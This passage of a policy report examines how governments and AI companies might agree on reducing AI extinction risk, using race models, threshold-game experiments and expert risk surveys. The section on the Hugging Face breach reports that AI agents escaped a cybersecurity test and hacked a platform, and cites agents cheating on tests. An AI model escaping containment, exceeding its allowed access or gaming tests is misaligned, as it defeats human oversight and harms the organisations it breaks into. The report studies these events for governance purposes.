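# Building international consensus on reducing AI extinction risk without decision paralysis

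## What has to be agreed, by whom, and what paralysis means

Since 2023, governments, companies and scientists have been trying to agree on how to lower the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) leads to human extinction. They disagree about how large the risk is and what to do about it, and so far they have produced many statements and few binding rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

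An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as an irreversible collapse. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. It is one of several routes to existential risk (people could also use AI to make a pathogen), and many cases would fall far short of catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. They argue that such a loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine human control, have a propensity to do so, and are deployed with the access and opportunity they need. Experts disagree about whether such a scenario is plausible.

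A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. This relative definition makes rules hard to draft, because a model at the frontier this year will be ordinary in two years, while its abilities and any danger that comes with them stay the same.

### The Hugging Face breach

Between May and July 2026, AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight.

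Until then the case for worrying about loss of control had rested mostly on theory and laboratory demonstrations. In February a review by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. After the breach Bengio, who chairs the review and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory" (Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*, 2026). The breach is much weaker evidence about extinction, because getting into a company's servers falls far short of holding off every attempt to shut a system down.

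The breach still drew responses from governments. Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July. In early September, the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) described reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies as "a warning shot to us all". Later that month, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, briefed the UN Security Council, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). In the same week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two countries agreed to open a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Xinhua's notice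 did not mention the breach, so the link between the two is inferred from the timing and subject.

### From shared testing to a ban

A mitigation is any measure people take to lower the risk, from a test to a halt in development. Current proposals range roughly from weak measures, which do some good even if important developers don't take part, to strong ones, which a single non-participant can undo entirely.

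Shared testing is the mildest option. Developers run the same tests on their models, or let the same outside evaluators run them, and share the results. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, proposes a detailed version, with a common framework for evaluating frontier models that includes shared risk categories, disclosure thresholds and a minimum level of transparency. Only a few companies make frontier models, so they could begin without a treaty. If one refuses, the others still learn something about their own models.

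Incident reporting means documenting and sharing cases in which an AI system failed or someone misused it. Companies have to act first because they have the facts, but they also have reasons to keep an embarrassing failure quiet, and news of a dangerous model in a rival country has to pass between governments. At the Security Council, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for "accurate and speedy" reporting and secure channels for it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The agreement between Washington and Beijing shows that two states are enough to set up such a channel, though whether theirs will work is uncertain. In mid-November it was still unclear from the available public statements who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds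 Remain Unclear* (2026).

With licensing, a developer needs a government's permission before it may proceed. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing of frontier AI. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, responded to that week's speeches in *Statement* (2026). He wants a stricter form of licensing, in which companies would have to guarantee that a system is controllable and safe before they develop it and again before they release it. Any state can license the developers on its own soil. The United States and China dominate AI development, so licensing by those two would cover most of what matters. Other countries' only leverage is access to their markets, and Aguirre wants them to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. Such a threat would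 matter to companies if it came from the European Union, but probably not if it came from a small economy acting alone.

Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development so that safety work and oversight can keep up. A company can slow down by itself, and Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had done so before and would do so again. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a competitor, and ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week or so since they first called for pacing the frontier. Calls for pacing therefore stress coordination. According to Fortune (2026), staff of several AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 that urged Washington to back an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, but did not ask any company to slow down at that time. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming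 Peace* (2026) similarly calls for a "coordinated slowdown" supported by robust evaluations and verification (the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement). Pacing can hold only if every leading developer takes part, which in practice requires at least the American and Chinese governments.

A capability threshold is a measured level of AI ability at which agreed duties begin. Under a hypothetical agreement, for example, if a model can copy itself to outside servers without help, its developer must stop training until independent evaluators have checked the safeguards. Companies already write such rules for themselves. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which typically consist of these if-then commitments. The idea is newer between states. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier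 AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders, proposes that states explore an institution that could convene them when a model crosses a threshold. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which has more than 300 prominent backers, seeks international limits on unacceptable risks. A threshold's strength depends entirely on the duty attached to it, which can range from a weak one, such as holding a meeting, to a severe one, such as stopping training. Either way, the states that host frontier developers have to accept the duty before they know when it will apply or to whom, and somebody they all trust has to do the measuring.

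A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that reasons and solves problems better than humans, is furthest along the scale. More than 800 technology leaders, researchers and public figures called for a halt to its development in October 2025 (Nation Thailand, *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, 2025). Aguirre demands a narrower halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Two or three states could enforce a ban for as long as only their companies are able to break it. Once companies elsewhere can too, nearly all states would have to join, or developers could move to the ones that had not.

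### Decision rules and forums

In everyday speech consensus means broad agreement, but diplomats use the word for a decision rule under which a text is adopted if no party formally objects. Unanimity requires every party to vote in favour. Majority rule requires more than half of the votes, though some bodies require two thirds for important questions.

Suppose 193 states consider a text, 190 support it, two keep silent and one objects. The text passes under majority voting but fails under consensus, because one state objects. If the objector keeps silent instead, the text passes by consensus but still fails under unanimity, because three states have not voted for it. Consensus therefore lets an unenthusiastic government allow a text through without endorsing it, which is a large part of its appeal. It also gives every party a veto, the power to stop a decision that the others want. Voting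 systems can include vetoes too. In the Security Council, nine of the 15 members can pass a resolution unless one of the five permanent members votes against it.

| Forum | Dates | Membership | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Bletchley Park, November 2023; Seoul, May 2024; Paris, February 2025; New Delhi, February 2026 | States, companies and others, at the host's invitation | No vote; each state signs or declines |
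| UN scientific panel on AI | Since August 2025 | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | Issues findings; decides nothing for states |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Geneva, July 2026; New York, May 2027 | All governments, with other stakeholders | Discussion |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Talks on autonomous weapons since 2014 | States that have joined the convention | Consensus |
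| G7 | Yearly summits; AI process since 2023 | Seven large democracies, with the EU | Consensus |
| US-China AI dialogue | Agreement September 2026; talks due November 2026 | Two states | Both must agree |

Several of these bodies cannot decide on a mitigation at all. UNRIC's *AI explained* describes the UN panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page describes a forum where every country has a seat and can discuss cooperation and share good practice. A summit declaration follows none of the three rules. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (2026) reports that dozens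 of countries signed the New Delhi declaration and that the United States had declined to sign its predecessor in Paris. A country that declines to sign does not prevent others from signing, but it remains free of the declaration's commitments.

### Four kinds of stalling

Strictly speaking, a group is in decision paralysis when it keeps deliberating without deciding while the harm from delay grows. A group that decides to wait until a fixed date for better evidence is not paralyzed, because it has made a decision, perhaps a good one. People also use the term for all sorts of failed negotiations, but many of these have other causes and need different remedies.

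Sometimes a government does not want the measure. This is real disagreement, and it shows when the government keeps refusing no matter what the others promise to do. The Brussels Times reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, rejected any form of global governance for AI at the New Delhi summit, and he did not offer to accept it if China went first.

Coordination failure looks similar from a distance, because nothing happens there either. All the parties end up worse off than if they had acted together. Each refuses to act alone but says, in public or in private, that it would act if the others did. The company staff who wanted tools for pacing, and did not ask their own employers to slow down first, were describing a problem of this kind. More evidence of danger may do little for people who already share the fear, because they need some assurance that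 the others will act too.

Decision paralysis, in the strict sense, is endless deliberation. Delegates renew the mandate, commission another study and schedule the next session without setting a deadline for a yes-or-no decision. But the length of talks alone is weak evidence of paralysis. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and an outsider could not tell from that number alone whether the cause was indecision or obstruction.

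Obstruction is delay that one party wants, usually because it gains something while the talks go on. An obstructor raises a new objection, often about the agenda or the venue, each time the others concede a point, while its own AI programme continues at full speed. A cautious government acting in good faith can behave much like this for a session or two. Its response when the others grant exactly what it asked for shows whether it is obstructing.

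These causes can mix within one government. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, adding that "we're leading now over China by a lot" (ABC News). Within days the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The speech could reflect real disagreement with worldwide rules, fear of being the only one to slow down, or a front-runner's preference for more time without limits. Offering a strictly bilateral limit, with verification that both sides trusted, would help to separate these explanations, because a government whose only worry was its rival would have reason to accept.

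## Why actors who share a fear fail to act together

Two developers can both believe that AI might kill everyone and still build it as fast as they can. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has more than one explanation for this, and each points to a different remedy.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose developers A and B each choose between holding back and racing. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's rank first and B's second.

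| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A holds back, B races | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races, B holds back | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two developers, A and B, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, though they would each have got 3 if both had held back. Trust alone doesn't solve this, because a developer that was certain its rival would hold back would still race.

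In an assurance game, each party prefers to cooperate if it expects the others to, and not otherwise. The game has two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which no party gains by changing only its own choice. In one, all the parties hold back, and in the other, they all race. A believable promise may be enough to get them to hold back, but they may also race because of a groundless suspicion.

The columns differ only in whether a developer would rather win alone or have everyone hold back. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons to illustrate a true prisoner's dilemma. Building them lowers a state's payoff by 1 but lets it take 2 from an unarmed rival, so each state builds them. In that example the weapons do not endanger their owner, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control could kill the winner along with everyone else, which makes winning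 alone much less attractive.

Journalists and politicians mostly talk about the prisoner's dilemma. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) used the phrase for AI companies that would all benefit from slowing down but fear falling behind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) found the same structure in the usual case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can, and rejects that case. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the United States and China are in an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman reason that both countries should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence if it has a real chance of starting a war, escaping control or upending a state's own political system.

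Some company heads describe their preferences this way too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was willing to advocate a pause if every competitor paused, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. This is weak evidence, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma also gains when rivals hold back and so has reason to say the same thing.

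### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents a mathematical model of a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

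In the model, every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. All the teams fear a disaster, and the model shows how much that fear still affects their choices when they compete.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, one of n teams can raise its chance of winning by ε/μ if it lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that is above 1. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety, while five choose s = 0.4, which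 leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster for the same μ and e when teams know more.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes this race more dangerous, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 therefore means a 70% chance of disaster. Extra teams usually add to the danger too, but a larger field lowers the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to gamble.

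The teams in this model choose only once, so no team can see a rival slow down and then slow down too, which is how most people imagine a race ending.

### Race models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models disagree about whether a worse catastrophe makes racers more careful. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, starts from a two-player prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reports their finding that this becomes a coordination game once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

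Tan thinks this holds only before the race begins. Suppose it is under way, and a rival will soon launch a system with a 20% chance of ruining everyone. If developer A waits, it faces that 20% risk and otherwise loses the race. If A launches first at the same risk, it otherwise wins. Ruin would be equally bad for A either way, so its severity doesn't affect the choice. Tan concludes that greater danger deters nobody, and that smaller disasters will not work as warnings either. He suggests making developers liable for unsafe launches and having winners share the prize.

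The cancellation depends on the assumption that A's restraint does nothing to lower the risk, which Fudenberg and Koh drop. In their July model, two firms advance until they stop for good, and disaster can strike only while at least one is still advancing. Once its rival has stopped, a firm gains by continuing only if another month of progress raises its profits by a larger percentage than the month's chance of disaster. If profits would grow by 2%, for example, the firm continues when the chance of disaster is 1% and stops when it is 3%. When the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, one can stop knowing that the other will then want to stop too. But racing until disaster can become self-fulfilling when news of a stop travels slowly, or when each firm strongly suspects that its rival will never stop.

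In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and restart while safety research catches up. When risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the main kind they study. At intermediate risk, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria, and at high risk, only restraint is. Faster safety research shortens pauses, which widens the range of risk levels at which restraint can last.

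*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches similar conclusions about two unequal states. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and it allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning safely. If the states think the harm would be great enough, both pause without any agreement. If they think it would be small, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, in some cases each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and in others the leader pauses while the state behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

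An AI race can change from one kind of game to another. It looks like a prisoner's dilemma while the profit from the next advance outweighs the danger to the developer itself, and like an assurance game once it no longer does. The assurance game is the better description for someone who believes that the next few advances could end in extinction. But Tan's result suggests that the race is no longer an assurance game if the rival will continue regardless.

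*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the damage done by competition among three labs as they move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top scientists in every field. The move takes 18 months if the labs race, and 69 if a common rule sets the share of computing power that each puts into research. The rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a published scenario, so they are weak evidence about real labs. In the model, the labs race because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates and because each wants to win. The wish to win accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing in this scenario, averaged over both orders of removing the two causes. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gains much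 less safety than it would from a common rule.

In most of these models, more competitors make things worse. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry among more firms moves its resources from safety to speed. When the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe an opposite case, in which firms delay launching to learn from a rival's experiments.

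### When nobody knows where the danger begins

With more than two developers, the danger may depend on their total restraint. Economists call this a threshold public good because everyone benefits, whether or not they contributed, but only if total contributions reach a certain level.

In this example, ten developers can each give up to 10 units of restraint, such as months of delay, and lose 1 for each unit they give. If their combined restraint is less than the amount needed to prevent a catastrophe, each also loses 30. The table shows what one developer can expect if it gives 5 units or none. In the first two rows, everyone knows that 50 units are needed. In the last two, the number needed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100.

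| Units needed | This developer gives | Result if the other nine give 5 each | Result if the others give nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 5 | −5 | −35 |
| Exactly 50 | 0 | −30 | −30 |
| Between 0 and 100 | 5 | −20 | −33.5 |
| Between 0 and 100 | 0 | −16.5 | −30 |

When the threshold is known, this is an assurance game with ten players. A developer should give 5 if the others do, because it would save 5 but lose 30 by withholding. If the others give nothing, it should also give nothing, because it cannot reach the threshold of 50 alone.

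When the threshold is uncertain, each extra unit given lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 3 to the ten developers together but only 0.3 (1% of 30) to the giver, who gives up 1. So nobody gives any, and everyone loses 30. If each had given 10, they would all have been safe and lost only that 10. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, although the catastrophe is as bad as before and the developers fear it just as much.

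The economist Scott Barrett worked out this theory for climate treaties in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013). He showed that when countries know the threshold, and the loss from crossing it far exceeds the cost of avoiding it, a treaty only has to coordinate them. In his phrase, "nature herself enforces an agreement", because a country that withdraws brings the catastrophe on itself. Uncertainty about the threshold weakens that penalty, since any one country's contribution then changes the odds only slightly. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be doesn't have this effect. If the loss in the example ranged from 20 to 40 but still averaged 30, developers who go by the average would make the same choices.

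Cooperation can survive a little uncertainty about the threshold. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) limits the width of the uncertain range to X/(c − b), where X is each party's loss from catastrophe, c is the cost of a unit and b is any side benefit the giver gets from it. With a loss of 30, a cost of 1 and no side benefit, the range can be up to 30 units wide. If the threshold is somewhere between 40 and 60, a unit is worth 1.5 to its giver, and giving 6 each is an equilibrium. If it is between 30 and 70, a unit is worth only 0.75, less than it costs, and cooperation collapses.

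### The threshold experiments

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. Over ten rounds each could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the students kept whatever they had left. If it did not, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. Most groups missed the target, and even at 90% only five of ten reached it. Failure at 10% is unsurprising, since a student who pays nothing keeps €36 on average and one who pays a fair share keeps €20. At 90% a student who pays nothing would keep only €4 on average, so the failures at that level need another explanation.

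Barrett blames the rules, which did not let the students communicate. He calculates that a treaty among the six would have held. If one player had left, the other five would have done best to contribute €84 in total, leaving the sixth to pay the missing €36 and keep €4 instead of €20. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* supports the point about communication with a later experiment, in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. This was true even of culturally mixed groups, though the messages did not change how committed free riders behaved.

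*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment that varied the uncertainty facing players who could communicate. The experiment put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten at €1, and lost €15 if the group bought too few. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and made a non-binding pledge. In 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg reported on narrower ranges of uncertainty.

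| Study | Group size | What the group had to contribute | Groups that made certain of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues, 90% risk | 6 | €120 | 5 of 10 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012 | 10 | 150 chips | 8 of 10 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012 | 10 | 150 chips, size of loss uncertain | 10 of 10 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012 | 10 | 100 to 200 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012 | 10 | 100 to 200 chips, size of loss uncertain | 0 of 10 |
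| Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014 | 10 | 145 to 155 chips | 4 of 10 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014 | 10 | 140 to 160 chips | 0 of 10 |
| Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014 | 10 | 135 to 165 chips | 0 of 10 |

The formula puts the limit in this game at a range of 15.8 chips, and cooperation did break down between ranges of 10 and 20. The 2014 study reports 500 students, but its results for a known threshold and for the widest range match the 2012 results exactly. It probably reused the 2012 groups, so the two studies are not fully independent.

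The students' pledges may interest diplomats more than the success rates. When the threshold was uncertain, groups proposed higher targets than when it was known (an average of 166 chips, against 152) but contributed about half as much (77, against 151). With a known threshold, 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged, while 82% gave less than they had pledged when the threshold was uncertain and the loss was fixed. Players said they had used proposals and pledges to get others to contribute.

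Pure self-interest would have reduced cooperation to zero, but some remained. The review passage in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* confirms that coordination collapses when the threshold is uncertain, but that people still cooperate more than they do when there is no threshold.

### From student groups to AI developers

Nobody knows at what level of capability AI would become able to cause extinction, or whether there is a single level. On Barrett's theory, this uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Governments do not solve the problem by writing a capability threshold into an agreement. Crossing that threshold does not in itself cause a catastrophe, so the parties have to penalize whoever crosses it.

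But the students stood to lose only €15, and extinction would be far worse. If each developer in the restraint example stood to lose more than 100 in a catastrophe, instead of 30, a unit of restraint would be worth more than 1 to the developer that gave it, even with the threshold anywhere from 0 to 100. Each developer would then give all it could, without any agreement. Barrett makes a similar point about theories that treat some catastrophes as infinitely bad, arguing that countries that believed them would act alone. The prisoner's dilemma may therefore disappear for people who are sure that the danger is real. But a developer's incentive depends on the loss it expects, and a loss of 300 that it thinks is only 10% likely is an expected loss of 30, the same as in the original example.

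The frontier also has fewer players than most of these experiments. If the ten developers merged into two, each with five times as much to lose and five times as much restraint to give, a unit of restraint would be worth 1.5 to the developer giving it, and both would restrain themselves. Two players can also respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's July model, the danger works like an unknown threshold, and the firms still stop if the risk is high and they can see each other stop. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments contributed only once, so they couldn't respond to cheating.

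AI is harder in another respect than a game in which players contribute chips to a shared total, where one player can make up another's shortfall. Restraint by nine AI developers may not stop the tenth. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and warns that the least cautious may determine the outcome. Few of those programmes are near the frontier, so for now two states or a handful of companies can do a great deal.

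Actors also have unequal stakes. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated Milinski's game with starting sums between €20 and €60 and found that players shared the burden unfairly. In an AI race, inequality also affects who wants to stop. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the state that is behind may keep racing because its rival has paused.

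The students had no prize to win, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Even a small prize can break an agreement when the threshold is uncertain. Suppose that the threshold lies between 40 and 60 and that all ten developers give 6. A developer would save 6 by dropping out but create a 30% chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of 9, so it stays. Now suppose that it would also gain 5 from pulling ahead if no catastrophe occurred. The 70% chance of that gain is worth 3.5, which brings the benefit of dropping out to 9.5, more than the expected loss.

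One experiment suggests that rivalry can influence people's choices more than danger does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people compete for a prize by choosing repeatedly between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose the safe option no more often at 90% than at 60%. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind, though the researchers had not planned those last comparisons. Because the setback hit only the player who took the risk, the experiment does not show how people treat a danger they share.

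The models seem to disagree about whether hiding progress makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues find ignorance safest, while in Fudenberg and Koh's September model, a delay before rivals see each other's true capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. When firms can respond to each other, seeing a rival's progress early lets them act before it builds a large lead, which makes cheating less rewarding. The September model seems closer to the situation of AI developers, who make decisions every week and keep their best models private for a time. It also gives a reason for verification. But openness does not always help, because in the July model, firms with moderate trust in each other may use faster information to wait for the other to stop first.

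### Whether states share the fear at all

In all these games the players fear the catastrophe, but the leaders of the most powerful states may not. "Whoever wins with AI wins," President Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Analysts told ABC News that out-of-control AI would in theory threaten both the United States and China, but they disagreed about how likely such a catastrophe was. A government that races because it thinks the danger is remote disagrees with the others about the risk and does not face the dilemma these games describe.

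The rewards of winning the AI race may be as badly described as the dangers. An article in Lawfare argues that US-China competition over AI has no finish line and that a temporary lead brings only minimal rewards. If so, governments are pursuing a decisive win that does not exist, and correcting that belief might do as much to help them act together as convincing them of the danger.

Roussel and colleagues reply that their model depends on how harmful states think losing control would be, and that this perception is changing. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, and polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Anthony Aguirre, one of the co-authors, heads the organisation behind the letter. This evidence shows that researchers and the American public are worried,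 but it shows little about what decision-makers in Washington and Beijing believe. At the September summit President Xi said that AI must stay "always under human control", which may reflect real fear or only diplomatic courtesy. Roussel and colleagues also say that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

Developers can sometimes prevent a catastrophe even if some of them doubt it will happen. In the earlier example, ten developers know that 50 units are needed. If some of them put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, they expect to lose 3 units, less than the 5 they would contribute, so they give nothing. The others can cover for up to five such sceptics, because five believers giving 10 each still reach 50 and avoid a loss of 30. This works only if extra restraint by some developers can make up for a lack of it in others. If one unrestrained developer can cause the catastrophe,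 a single sceptic at the frontier can undo the efforts of the rest.

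## How far experts disagree about extinction risk

Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction range from zero to near certainty. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun at 0% and the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100%. In September 2026, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reported that researcher's similar estimate for the next decade alone.

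Lists of individual experts' estimates are poor data. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as about 50%, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists it as 10–20%. The latter also warns that many experts give no time frame and that they mean different things by "doom". Surveys and forecasting panels are more useful because everyone in them answers the same question.

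### Panels and surveys since 2022

The newest panel estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years.

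In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert sees a 1% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 5% and 10%. These figures include catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, and leave the rest alive, so the chance of extinction should be lower.

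The best-known survey of AI researchers, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. It asked some of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that roughly 40% of the researchers saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes.

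A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated several risks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the median estimates for AI in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

| Year | Who answered | What AI would cause | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | LEAP experts | Deaths of more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
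| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | Deaths of more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| 2022 | AI experts in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Deaths of more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

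The 2022 and 2026 expert panels considered the same kind of catastrophe, and the later medians are no higher, although AI improved enormously in between. These medians show no sign of growing alarm up to June 2026, but they are weak evidence that anyone became calmer, because the two panels had different members.

Researchers also rarely raise extinction unprompted. In summer 2024 a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,200 of them, and Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks than benefits. When the team asked what one thing worried them most, only 3% named existential risks. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, since someone can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry more about a more likely problem.

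### Why the numbers differ

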